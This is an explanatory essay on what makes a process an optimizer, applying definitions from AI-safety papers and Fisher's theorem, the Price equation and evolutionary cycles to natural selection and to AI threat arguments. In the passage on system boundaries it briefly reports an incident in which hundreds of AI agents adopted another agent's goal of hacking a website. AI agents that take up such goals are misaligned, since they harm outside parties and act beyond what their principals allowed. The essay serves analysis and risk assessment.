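*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal workings rather than its behaviour. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap runs no search, so it isn't an optimizer, although the person who designed it was. Humans also count as optimizers, but plants mostly don't, because they follow rules of thumb that evolution selected.

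Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as an optimizer that selects organisms for inclusive fitness, but they warn in a footnote that the analogy would not hold up under intense scrutiny. Read literally, their definition seems to exclude evolution, because a population of beetles contains no rule for scoring its members. Some beetles just leave more offspring than others. A training program, by contrast, contains a rule for scoring a network and applies it.

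The definition is easy to apply when researchers can see how a system works, but they often can't. A system might also be dangerous without searching. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that "optimizer" covers two different things, selection and control, and that Hubinger and colleagues define only selection and explicitly rule out control. A thermostat is an example of control because it steers a room's temperature without trying out a range of rooms and keeping the best.

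### Whether a goal helps to predict the behaviour

The remaining proposals build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in treating a system as having goals when doing so helps them predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by stating what it does for each input, or as an agent, by stating what function it optimizes. They then use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone.

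That probability is subjective, so two people could reach opposite verdicts about the same product of natural selection without either making a mistake. An ecologist who knows nothing about a bird's genes may predict its clutch size best by assuming it lays the number of eggs that leaves the most surviving chicks. A geneticist who has traced the relevant genes might predict it better from the mechanism.

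*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) objects that Orseau's approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might then count as an agent that reduces the flow of water. The paper proposes instead that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would change its prices, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

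Peppered moths show how the test applies to selection. When soot blackens the tree trunks, pale colouring no longer hides a moth from birds. The individual moth stays pale and fails the test, but its lineage turns dark over generations, so the lineage together with the selection acting on it passes. This adaptation happens by trial and error, which Kenton and colleagues allow. In their main example, a mouse can find out over repeated trials that the cheese has moved. Passing their test is therefore not evidence of foresight.

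MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure goal-directedness by degree. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. For every level of success that a cheese-seeking mouse could have, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, and then keep whichever predicts the real mouse best. Here that is a model mouse that picks the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's moves is

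0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A coin toss would give ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that wanders at random scores 0.

For natural selection, the choice might be which of two competing alleles takes over. Luck plays a part in a small population, so suppose the fitter allele wins 80 per cent of the time. Selection then scores 0.19 for the goal of spreading the fitter allele. If instead a selfish type always wins and mean fitness drops each time, selection scores the maximum of 0.69 for the goal of raising mean fitness, because the measure gives the same score to a system that reliably does the worst thing as to one that reliably does the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives a negative score to systems that do worse than chance,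 and anyone applying the measure to a distributed process should use it.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

All of these definitions face the problem that someone can choose an objective that makes any behavior optimal. For example, someone could toss a coin ten times, write down the sequence, which is one of 1,024, and then declare that the coin ranks this sequence above all others. The coin would then have exerted 10 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's formula. Hubinger and colleagues note that, in the same way, a brick perfectly pursues the objective of behaving like that brick. Even more simply, a utility function that gives every outcome zero makes whatever a system does optimal.

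The economist Robin Hanson raised the problem in the first comment on *Optimization*, adding that it didn't seem to cause much trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that a belief about a system's preferences has to predict something in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. The coin fails this test because its next ten tosses have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of repeating its "favourite" sequence. His follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, adds a second test, whether mentioning a goal shortens the full description of what happened. Naming the coin's favourite sequence takes ten binary digits, as many as recording the tosses, so mentioning it doesn't shorten the description. For a distributed process, this means first naming what it supposedly maximizes, then checking that against cases that weren't used to choose it.

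Two papers from 2025 argue that no such precaution makes goal-directedness an objective property. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that calling something an agent depends on four prior choices: where its boundary lies, which variables could count as causes of its actions, what separates a meaningful goal from a trivial one, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has a goal under some choices and none under others. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later.

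*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concentrates on the practical difficulties of identifying a system's goals. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and we can't tell which from its run. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier reading the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. That is a harsh test, and other ways of looking inside a network might do better.

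Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MacDermott's method assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically to it. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Methods that do handle this mutual influence need computation that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a problem for measuring distributed processes such as markets, which consist almost entirely of such influence. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest simulating groups of agents and watching what behaviour emerges, though they don't object to using the existing measures as rough tools in suitable settings.

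The conclusion that agency depends on a frame is less damaging than it sounds, because observers using different frames can still agree about what will happen. For example, two observers can disagree about a train's speed because one of them is moving, but agree that it is about to crash. Anyone who argues that a system is a threat also has to specify the harm and who might try to prevent it, which settles much of the frame.

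### Where the system ends

It doesn't always settle the boundary, and moving the boundary can change the verdict on natural selection without any change in the organisms.

If we draw the boundary around one gene, selection may steadily raise an allele's frequency and restore it after disturbances, as with the sickle-cell allele. But if doctors eradicated malaria, which lies outside this boundary, selection would push the allele's frequency toward nearly zero instead of 10 per cent. The steadiness of the process therefore depends partly on its surroundings staying the same.

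If we draw the boundary around **one species**, the system also includes the other genes and the behaviour of other members. Mean fitness can then fall while selection is working normally, because sex breaks up good combinations of genes or because selfishness spreads.

Progress can disappear when the system's boundary includes both a predator and its prey. Suppose foxes catch a rabbit in 20 of every 100 chases. Faster rabbits leave more offspring, and after many generations the foxes succeed in only 12. Faster foxes then do better than slow ones, and the catch rate rises back to 20. Someone studying only the rabbits would see selection keep improving their speed while something outside kept cancelling the benefit, whereas someone studying both species would see higher running speeds and an unchanged catch rate.

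If we draw the boundary around **a whole ecosystem**, there is usually no population of rival ecosystems to select among, so there is little reason to expect the ecosystem to maximize anything. It may still meet Flint's definition, as a forest that grows back after a fire may. Flint treats life on Earth as one optimizing system and defines an existential catastrophe as the event that pushes it out of its basin. If the target is as broad as the survival of life, the system could recover from a great deal, including the loss of humanity.

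The boundary can also include whatever designed or trained the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before and fail Kenton's test. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat passes if they count as part of the system. A trained network with fixed weights is like the thermostat, and its training process is like the designers. Another AI system can also have the designers' role. *Math for AI safety* describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took on a goal, supplied by another AI agent, of hacking the website Hugging Face. The goal came from outside each individual hacker, but from inside the group if the group includes the agent that supplied it.

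### The weakest definition that will do

The table shows how natural selection fares, and which of the four properties a system's meeting each definition would support.

| Definition | Does natural selection meet it? | Properties it supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Hits a small target** | Often, but not when types displace each other in a circle | Direction, up to now |
| **Returns after a disturbance** | Yes for the sickle-cell gene, not always for a species | Direction, steadiness and resistance, for the disturbances tested |
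| **Searches with a stored objective** | Not literally | Direction and steadiness, plus foresight if it compares predicted results |
| **Easier to describe as an agent than as a device** | Depends on what the observer knows about the genes | Direction in the observed behaviour |
| **Would adapt if its actions had other effects** | A lineage can, a single organism often can't | Direction, steadiness and some resistance |
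| **A goal predicts its choices** | Depends on the goal | Direction, by degree |

The sensible rule is to use the weakest definition that still includes the properties the threat argument needs. A stronger definition would exclude dangerous processes, as requiring internal search would exclude a market. If the definition is too weak, someone could show only that a process has a direction and then argue as though it also had a plan.

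The boundary should include everything that has to act or change for the harm to happen. It should normally exclude the people who might intervene, because the aim is to learn how the process responds to their intervention. But they should be included if their reactions are already part of how the process runs, as when public opposition grows along with the use of AI.

Someone who fears that competition will leave people out can therefore call a market an optimizer in Flint's sense, with companies and customers inside the boundary and the legislature outside. The test is whether companies find another way to replace people after a new law obstructs them. Predicting that the market will prevent the law before anyone drafts it requires evidence of planning, either by the market as a whole or by the companies in it, because that prediction assumes foresight.

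## Checking whether some quantity keeps rising

Direction is easier to measure than planning is to prove, so it makes sense to start by checking whether the process reliably raises the quantity it supposedly maximizes. MAX-B is the claim that natural selection reliably raises mean fitness, and the most famous argument for it is Fisher's fundamental theorem. The theorem is true, and for organisms that copy themselves the proof takes only a few lines. But it also holds in a population whose mean fitness falls in every generation, so it doesn't establish MAX-B.

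### The theorem for organisms that copy themselves

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, starts from the simplest model, in which offspring are always the same type as their parent. Let *q*ᵢ be the share of the population that belongs to type *i*, and let *w*ᵢ be the number of offspring that each member of that type leaves. Mean fitness, w̄, is the sum of *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ over all the types. One generation later, the type's share is *q*ᵢ′ = *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ/w̄, so it has changed by

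Δ*q*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − w̄)/w̄.

Now keep each type's fitness at its old value, and work out how much mean fitness changes just because the shares have changed. This is the Fisherian partial change:

Σ Δ*q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ = Σ *q*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − w̄)*w*ᵢ/w̄.

Deviations from an average always cancel out, so Σ *q*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − w̄) = 0. Subtracting w̄ from the last *w*ᵢ therefore makes no difference to the sum, and

partial change = Σ *q*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − w̄)²/w̄ = (variance in fitness)/(mean fitness).

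A variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and neither can the partial change. That change is zero only when all the types present are equally fit.

In the first section's example, three quarters of a population left two offspring each and the rest left four. Mean fitness is 2.5 and the variance is 0.75, so the partial change is 0.75/2.5 = 0.3. If both types keep leaving as many offspring as before, mean fitness rises by exactly that amount. The partial change is also 0.3 in the version where everyone leaves 0.6 fewer offspring because selfishness spreads, since it leaves out that loss.

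George Price, whose reading of Fisher's theorem the first section described, also found an equation that keeps track of both parts. Let *z*ᵢ be any measurable trait of type *i*, and Δ*z*ᵢ the difference between the type's descendants and the type itself. The Price equation is

Δz̄ = Σ Δ*q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + Σ *q*ᵢ′Δ*z*ᵢ.

The first sum is the change due to some types leaving more descendants than others. The second is the change in the trait between ancestors and their descendants. If the trait is fitness, the first sum is Fisher's partial change, and the second is the loss of 0.6 in the selfishness example.

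Some critics consider the Price equation empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you always have to score one goal more than your opponent. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), Frank replies that he had himself called it a mathematical tautology, and that much useful mathematics consists of writing the same thing in two ways. But he accepts that the equation alone can't follow a population through several generations. Predicting the next generation also requires a rule for how fitness responds to the new shares of each type.

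### A population that gets worse while the theorem holds

Suppose that a population consists of cooperators, who each give up one offspring to help everyone, and defectors, who don't. If *x* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator has fitness 1 + 3*x* and a defector has 2 + 3*x*. Mean fitness is then

*x*(1 + 3*x*) + (1 − *x*)(2 + 3*x*) = 2 + 2*x*.

It is highest, at 4, when everyone cooperates, and lowest, at 2, when nobody does. If 90 per cent start as cooperators, one generation has the following effect.

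| | At the start | One generation later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of cooperators | 0.900 | 0.876 |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 3.70 | 3.63 |
| Fitness of a defector | 4.70 | 4.63 |
| Mean fitness | 3.80 | 3.75 |

The two types differ by one offspring, so the variance in fitness is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the partial change is 0.09/3.80 = +0.024. But the share of cooperators has dropped by 0.024, which reduces each individual's number of offspring by three times as much, or 0.071. The total change is 0.024 − 0.071 = −0.047.

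The same thing happens in every later generation. Defectors always leave one more offspring than cooperators, so cooperation keeps declining toward zero and mean fitness toward 2. The total change in mean fitness is always −2 times the partial change. Both changes are largest in size when 41 per cent of the population cooperates, when the partial change is +0.086 and mean fitness falls by 0.172 in a generation. Over the whole decline from *x* = 0.9, the partial changes add up to +0.9, while mean fitness falls by 1.8.

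Mean fitness would rise as cooperation disappeared if the types affected each other less. With a benefit of cooperation of 0.5*x* instead of 3*x*, the partial change from the same starting point would be +0.058 and the total change +0.029. The variance in fitness is 0.09 in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether mean fitness rises or falls. That depends on the second sum in the Price equation.

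### The theorem for sexual populations

Fisher's own theorem covers sexual reproduction, in which parents pass on single alleles instead of whole genotypes. He therefore gave each allele an *average effect* on fitness. Informally, as Birch explains it, this is the average change in fitness we would see if we took individuals at random and gave each one an extra copy of the allele. Formally, we write the fitness of an organism with alleles *i* and *j* as

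*W*ᵢⱼ = *β*ᵢ + *β*ⱼ + *ε*,

where *ε* is an error. The average effects are the values of *β* that make the squared errors as small as possible on average across the population. The *additive genetic variance* is the variance of the fitted values *β*ᵢ + *β*ⱼ. It measures how much of the variation in fitness we can account for by adding up the separate effects of alleles. If *P*ᵢ is the frequency of allele *i*, the theorem for one gene is

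2 Σ (*P*ᵢ′ − *P*ᵢ)*β*ᵢ = (additive genetic variance)/(mean fitness).

The left side is again a partial change, with the average effects fixed at their old values. Ewens and Lessard (2015) note in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that the division by mean fitness disappears in continuous time, which is the case Fisher considered.

Grafen works through a numerical example from Ewens and Lessard. Organisms with two copies of allele A have fitness 1.2 and make up 20 per cent of the population. Those with one copy have fitness 1.0 and those with none have 0.9, and each group makes up 40 per cent. In the best-fitting straight line through these values, each copy of A adds 0.143 to fitness. Selection raises the frequency of A from 0.40 to 0.44, so the partial change is 2 × 0.04 × 0.143 = 0.0114. The total change depends on how the organisms mate.

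| | Random mating | Self-fertilization |
|---|---:|---:|
| Partial change | +0.0114 | +0.0114 |
| Change from new combinations of alleles | −0.0041 | +0.0106 |
| Total change in mean fitness | +0.0074 | +0.0220 |

Self-fertilization halves the number of organisms with one copy of A and replaces them with equal numbers of the other two genotypes, whose average fitness is higher (1.05 compared with 1.0). Random mating makes organisms with one copy more common in this case. According to Birch, the population geneticist Warren Ewens thinks the theorem's real insight is that we can calculate the partial change without knowing who mates with whom.

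### Whether the partial change is the effect of selection

Fisher did not believe that mean fitness always rises. Ten pages after the theorem he gave a formula for the total change, which Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, rescued from neglect:

d*M*/d*t* = *W* − *D* − *M*/*C*.

*M* is mean fitness, measured as the population's growth rate, and *W* is the additive genetic variance. *D* is the rate at which a worsening environment reduces fitness, and the term *M*/*C*, where *C* is a constant, accounts for crowding. If *W* and *D* are equal, *M* returns to zero however large *W* and *D* are, so the population stops growing. Real populations may often be close to this state. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) describes the total change in fitness as usually near zero, because environmental losses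 offset the gains from selection.

Price reconstructed Fisher's argument but found it disappointing. He disliked that Fisher counted interactions between genes as part of the environment. He thought it a much worse defect that the standard of fitness keeps shifting, so that mean fitness always tends to increase yet stays close to zero. In 1989 Ewens concluded that the theorem lacks the biological substance Fisher claimed for it. He and Lessard later rejected both usual interpretations of the partial change, as the change due to gene frequencies and as the change due to natural selection.

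Grafen defends the second reading. He argues that selection has no foresight, so a measure of its effect should use the fitnesses that organisms have at the time. Later changes in fitness that result from the new gene frequencies should not count, even if selection caused them. He also proposes testing a measure of selection on a population whose genotypes are all equally fit. Selection does nothing there, but the population's average height can still change as mating puts alleles into new combinations. The measure should be zero in that case, as the partial change is. The total change in mean fitness can fail to show selection at all. When crowding holds a population at a constant size, fitness relative to the average always has a mean of 1, even while one allele is rapidly replacing another.

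These are good reasons for biologists to calculate Fisher's partial change, though Grafen later found that it leaves out one gain in mean fitness. In his 2020 model, selection against extreme individuals produces this gain by changing which alleles occur together.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, defends Fisher's method on causal grounds, comparing it to isolating the force of gravity from the path of a falling body, which also depends on friction and where the body started. The partial change is how mean fitness would change if gene frequencies changed and the average effects did not. Economists do the same calculation when they divide a pay gap between two groups into a part that comes from differences in, say, education and a part that comes from different pay for the same education. The second part corresponds to the part Fisher set aside, but economists often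 care more about it because it may reveal discrimination.

Frank doesn't expect the two camps to agree, and thinks biologists should understand both views. He also admits that the division between selection and environmental change is partly a matter of choice. In an earlier paper, *d'Alembert's direct and inertial forces acting on populations* (2015), he likens selection to the push of a car seat as the car accelerates, and the changing environment to the movement of the car around the passenger. Where the line between them falls depends on which inherited factors the biologist chooses to include.

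The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested a compromise, in which the partial change is the effect of selection *acting in a constant environment*. This only works if an allele's environment includes the rest of the organism's genes, as the sickle-cell allele illustrates. With the survival rates from the previous section and random mating, replacing a normal allele with a sickle-cell one raises fitness by 0.09 on average when 1 per cent of alleles are sickle-cell, and lowers it by 0.20 when 30 per cent are. Malaria is equally common in both cases, and each genotype survives equally well. The only difference is how often the sickle-cell allele is paired with another copy of itself.

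Birch replies that this makes the claim empty in the cases that matter. Selection works by changing genotype frequencies, so whenever an allele's effect depends on those frequencies, selection can't act without changing the environment in Okasha's sense. In the cooperator example, a constant environment would require defectors to spread while the share of cooperators stayed at 90 per cent, which is impossible. This leaves only the claim, already known to biologists, that selection raises mean fitness when the types don't affect each other and genes don't interact.

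Birch seems to be right about MAX-B, since it concerns where selection drives the population, and selection drives the cooperators toward the lowest mean fitness available. Grafen and Frank can still be right that the partial change is the best measure of how strongly selection acts at one moment. Grafen writes that a theorem stating that some quantity increases is of little interest in itself, and that the achievement lies in defining the quantity. But a threat argument is a prediction about what will happen to people, which depends on the total change.

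### Other quantities that never fall

If mean fitness can fall, perhaps selection increases something else. One candidate is information. Frank (2009), in *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information*, uses a measure that Fisher invented for statistics, which describes how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For a population in which each share *p*ᵢ changes at the rate ṗᵢ, it takes the form

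Σ *p*ᵢ(ṗᵢ/*p*ᵢ)².

When *p*ᵢ changes through selection, ṗᵢ/*p*ᵢ is the difference between a type's fitness and the mean fitness, so this is again the variance in fitness. Frank interprets it as information about the environment. Genes capture some of that information, and the rest is lost.

Frank's title uses "maximizes" in a narrow sense. What happened to the population fixes the total, and Frank chooses the average effects that let the genes account for as much of that total as possible. Fitting a line to house prices maximizes explained variation in the same way, but it doesn't show that houses maximize anything. Frank makes this choice because a population would approach its maximum fitness at exactly the resulting rate if the average effects stayed constant. He accepts that they don't in any realistic case, and he leaves open whether the link with information is a deep fact or an interesting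 analogy.

In his 2012 paper on information, Frank measures the information gained over a whole generation as Σ (*q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ′/*q*ᵢ). This can't be negative, because the change in a type's share and the logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old one never have opposite signs. For the first generation of the cooperator example, the gain is about 0.006. The population has gained information in the sense that its make-up now reflects slightly better the fact that defectors leave more offspring. The formula doesn't measure whether the change is making everyone worse off, as it is here. Frank says that no general conclusion about total evolutionary change follows, because too many other forces can disturb a population.

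The mathematician John Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives the variance a plainer meaning. He lets the number of each type, *P*ᵢ, grow at the rate *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ, where the fitness *f*ᵢ can depend on the numbers of all the other types. A short calculation gives ṗᵢ = (*f*ᵢ − f̄)*p*ᵢ, and therefore

Σ ṗᵢ²/*p*ᵢ = Σ *p*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − f̄)² = variance in fitness.

The left side of Baez's equation is the square of the speed at which the population's make-up changes, measured on a scale that gives more weight to changes in rare types. Baez concludes that variation in fitness causes change but may not cause progress. Adding up this speed over time gives a total that never falls, but the total doesn't show the direction in which the population has changed.

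Baez's result holds for almost any system whose quantities stay positive and change according to fixed rules. For example, suppose two water tanks hold equal amounts, and one loses 10 per cent of its water per hour while the other loses 30 per cent. If we treat these rates as fitnesses of −0.1 and −0.3, the mean is −0.2 and the variance is 0.01. The first tank's share of the remaining water grows by 0.05 per hour, so the squared speed is 0.05²/0.5 + 0.05²/0.5 = 0.01, which equals the variance, as the theorem states. Because the rates are constant, mean fitness also rises toward −0.1 as the slower-draining tank comes to hold most of the remaining water. The tanks meet MAX-B, although their future behaviour is no cause for concern.

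The third candidate, free fitness, allows for chance. The theoretical biologist Yoh Iwasa proposed it in 1988, by analogy with free energy in physics. It combines average fitness on a logarithmic scale with a term for how widely the possible states of a population are spread. The second term has more weight in small populations, where chance has a larger effect. Under fixed conditions, free fitness never falls, even though mutation and chance can make a population less fit.

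For example, suppose there are many small populations, and within each one all members carry the same allele, either A or the fitter B. In each period, 30 per cent of the A populations switch to B, and 10 per cent of the B populations switch to A through mutation and chance. In the long run, three quarters of the populations will have B. If all of them start with B, the proportion falls to 90 per cent after one period, then to 84 per cent, and continues toward 75. Average fitness falls throughout, while free fitness rises because the populations are spreading out over the two states.

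Free fitness is more useful for prediction than the other two because its highest point corresponds to a definite long-run mix of outcomes. But calculating it requires either that mix or the rates of switching, and anyone who has the rates can work out the mix directly. It also describes the collection of populations, any one of which may keep switching back and forth. If the environment changes the rates, free fitness becomes a different function with a different peak. A similar quantity rises as a pack of cards is shuffled and reaches its maximum when every order is equally likely, though the cards have no goal of being mixed.

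### Which quantity to follow

Finding that some quantity always rises is weak evidence of danger. The same could be true of leaking water, or a larger decrease in another part of the same change may outweigh the rise. The check has to measure the total change in the quantity that the threat argument is about.

This can also make a process look more worrying. In the cooperator population, mean fitness doesn't keep rising, but the share of defectors rises every generation from any mixed start. The Price equation explains the difference. Let *z* be 1 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator. Offspring are the same type as their parent, so the second sum is zero and the first accounts for the whole change, 0.09/3.80 = 0.024. They needn't have the same fitness as their parent, because fitness also depends on the rest of the population. Someone who feared a takeover by defectors would be right to,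 even though selection doesn't maximize mean fitness. The argument about competition in the second section is similar, since it doesn't require the economy as a whole to get better at anything.

The first step is to check whether each part of the process keeps its own value of the quantity as it grows, shrinks or copies itself. If it does, comparing that value with the part's success shows which way the total will move in the next step. If the value depends on what the other parts do, the only safe method is to measure the total before and after, starting from several different mixes. For the cooperators, two measurements of mean fitness, 3.80 and then 3.75, would have shown without any theorem that it can fall.

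Checking whether a quantity keeps rising requires several starting points, even when the parts of the process pass the quantity on unchanged, because the answer depends on where the process settles. For example, individuals inherit the sickle-cell allele intact, but selection raises its frequency only while it is rare.

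## Checking where the process settles, if it settles

A process that raises some quantity for a while may stop before reaching a peak, or never stop. MAX-A is the claim that a population settles at exactly the states where its mean fitness is at a peak. Checking this claim also tests whether the process raises the quantity steadily, because a process that returns to an earlier state can't have been raising the same quantity the whole time.

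### Where Wright's landscape is accurate

Each place on Sewall Wright's landscape is a possible mix of alleles, and selection moves a population uphill in mean fitness. As the first section explained, this picture is accurate for one gene if individuals mate at random and genotypes differ only in fixed chances of survival. If the gene has two alleles, one of them with frequency *q*, a generation of selection changes *q* by

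Δ*q* = [*q*(1 − *q*)/(2w̄)] × dw̄/d*q*.

The last factor is the slope of mean fitness against the allele's frequency, and everything before it is positive as long as both alleles are present. The allele therefore becomes more common when an increase in its frequency would raise mean fitness, and rarer when an increase would lower it. Its frequency stops changing where the slope is zero or where one allele has disappeared.

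The nearest peak isn't always the highest. Suppose the genotypes aa, Aa and AA have fitnesses of 1, 0.8 and 1.1. A population of only AA organisms would be the fittest, but if A starts at a frequency below 40 per cent, selection eliminates it, because too many of its copies are in Aa organisms.

### A peak where most individuals fall short

The sickle-cell allele satisfies MAX-A. Suppose that where malaria is common, people with no copy have a fitness of 0.9, people with one copy have 1 and people with two have 0.2, a slightly milder disease than in the earlier example. Mean fitness is then

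w̄ = 0.9(1 − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*² = 0.9 + 0.2*q* − 0.9*q*².

The slope, 0.2 − 1.8*q*, is zero at *q* = 1/9, where mean fitness reaches its maximum under random mating, 0.911. Selection stops there because the two alleles have the same average fitness. A sickle-cell allele is paired with a normal one eight times in nine, so its average fitness is (8/9) × 1 + (1/9) × 0.2 = 0.911. A normal allele's average fitness is (8/9) × 0.9 + (1/9) × 1, which is also 0.911.

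| Copies of the sickle-cell allele | Share of the population | Fitness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 79.0% | 0.9 |
| One | 19.8% | 1.0 |
| Two | 1.2% | 0.2 |

The population is at its peak, yet 79 per cent of its members have no protection from malaria and about 1 per cent have the disease. Its mean fitness is only 0.011 higher than that of a population without the allele. A population in which everyone had exactly one copy would have a mean fitness of 1, but only for one generation. A quarter of the children would inherit no copy and another quarter two, so mean fitness would drop to 0.775.

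### Resting places that are not peaks

With two genes, a population's mean fitness can fall and stay lower. The first section listed the three results Patrick Moran proved about this case in 1964, and a small example shows how the fall can happen. Suppose an organism's fitness is 1 if its two alleles differ at both genes, 0.8 if they match at both, and 0.5 if they differ at only one. If equal numbers of two pure-bred strains, AABB and aabb, mate at random, half their offspring are AaBb and the rest belong to one of the original strains, so the offspring's mean fitness is 0.9.

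If the genes are on different chromosomes, the AaBb parents also pass on the new combinations Ab and aB. Many of their descendants then have an unfavourable mixture, such as AABb. Mean fitness falls to 0.74 in the next generation and 0.71 in the one after, then levels off at 0.70. All four alleles stay at 50 per cent throughout, so their frequencies alone don't determine mean fitness. The population returns to this equilibrium after a small disturbance, even though mean fitness would be higher if A and B occurred together slightly more often.

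Selection favours the combinations AB and ab in every generation, but mating breaks them up faster than selection can restore them. According to Birch, Moran's model settled far from any peak, and Moran thought it discredited the idea of an adaptive landscape. Warren Ewens in 1968 and Samuel Karlin in 1975 added similar results.

Frequency dependence can lead a population to a trait value where every nearby alternative would be better, which biologists call an *evolutionary branching point*. For example, if medium-sized seeds are the most plentiful, a population of seed-eating birds with small beaks evolves larger ones, because birds with slightly larger beaks find more food. Once all the birds have medium beaks, they compete for the same seeds, and a bird with a somewhat smaller or larger beak can eat seeds that the others leave. The population may then split into a small-beaked group and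 a large-beaked group.

Whether a branching point is stable depends on what disturbs it. If something shifts the whole population's beak size a little, selection brings it back, but if a few birds with different beaks appear, their descendants spread. Anyone who says that a distributed process has settled should therefore test it both by pushing it away from its resting point and by introducing something new.

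### Going round in circles

Some populations never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, each choice beats one of the others and loses to the third. Suppose each individual leaves two offspring, plus the share of the population its type beats, minus the share that beats it.

| Type | Share now | Offspring each | Share one generation later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rock | 60% | 2.0 | 60% |
| Paper | 20% | 2.4 | 24% |
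| Scissors | 20% | 1.6 | 16% |

Paper spreads because rock is common and paper beats rock. Rock starts to decline in the following generation. Once paper is common, scissors spread, and then rock does. Mean fitness is 2 in every generation, because whatever one type gains another loses. Fisher's partial change for the step in the table is still +0.032. Selection favours the fitter types each time, but paper is no better when it takes over in the tenth cycle than it was in the first.

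In this model the swings also get wider. In a finite population, one type would eventually die out by chance, and the cycle would end. If rock died out first, for instance, scissors would eliminate paper.

Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock-scissors-paper game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, found such a cycle in wild side-blotched lizards in California. Males come in three types with different throat colours. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories with several females. They take mates from blue-throated males but can't watch all their females, so yellow-throated males, which look like females, can sneak in and mate. Blue-throated males hold small territories and guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow-throated males away. Sinervo and Lively built a model from their field data that predicted oscillations, and they observed the three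 types rise and fall over six years. This evidence establishes that the types take turns being common, but not that the cycle lasts indefinitely.

*Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors* (Kerr, Riley and colleagues, 2002) describes a laboratory experiment that showed what can stop a cycle. The experiment used three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One produces a toxin, another is sensitive to it, and the third is resistant but makes none. The toxin producer kills the sensitive strain. The resistant strain outgrows the producer because making toxin slows the producer's growth. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because the changes that keep the toxin out also reduce the resistant strain's uptake of nutrients.

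On plates where cells competed only with their neighbours, all three strains survived, with patches of one advancing into patches of another. In shaken flasks, where all the cells mixed, the producers soon eliminated the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced the producers. The strains had the same abilities in both settings, but each cell's influence reached further in the flasks. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, found the same dependence in a model where individuals can move. The types coexist when individuals move slowly, but one takes over when they move fast enough.

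### Yeast that loses to its ancestor

The lizard and bacterial types exist side by side. More surprisingly, a lineage can improve at every step and end up worse than where it started. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found a case in an experiment that had evolved about 600 yeast populations for 1,000 generations. From one population they revived frozen cells from the start, from generation 335 and from generation 1,000, and made them compete in pairs.

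The middle strain was 3.8 per cent fitter than the ancestor, and the late strain was 1.2 per cent fitter than the middle one. The late strain should therefore have been about 5 per cent fitter than the ancestor, but it often lost to the ancestor. The late strain could win if it made up enough of the starting mix.

The cause was a virus living inside the cells. The ancestor's virus made a toxin that kills other yeast, and also protected its host from that toxin. By generation 335, the population's virus had stopped making the toxin, and by generation 1,000 it no longer gave protection either. Losing protection did no harm until the researchers brought the ancestor back, because no cell in the population still made the toxin. When they removed the ancestor's virus beforehand, the late strain won by 4.3 per cent from every starting mix.

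Buskirk and colleagues put normal and defective viruses into the same yeast cells and found that the defective ones generally took over. The change made no measurable difference to how fast the yeast reproduced, so the defective viruses had not spread by helping the yeast. Selection was acting on the yeast and on the viruses inside it at the same time, and the combination left the lineage vulnerable. Buskirk and colleagues showed a full reversal in only one population, but the changes that contributed to it were common. About half of the 142 populations they examined had lost some or all of their killing ability, and about a tenth had lost both killing ability and protection.

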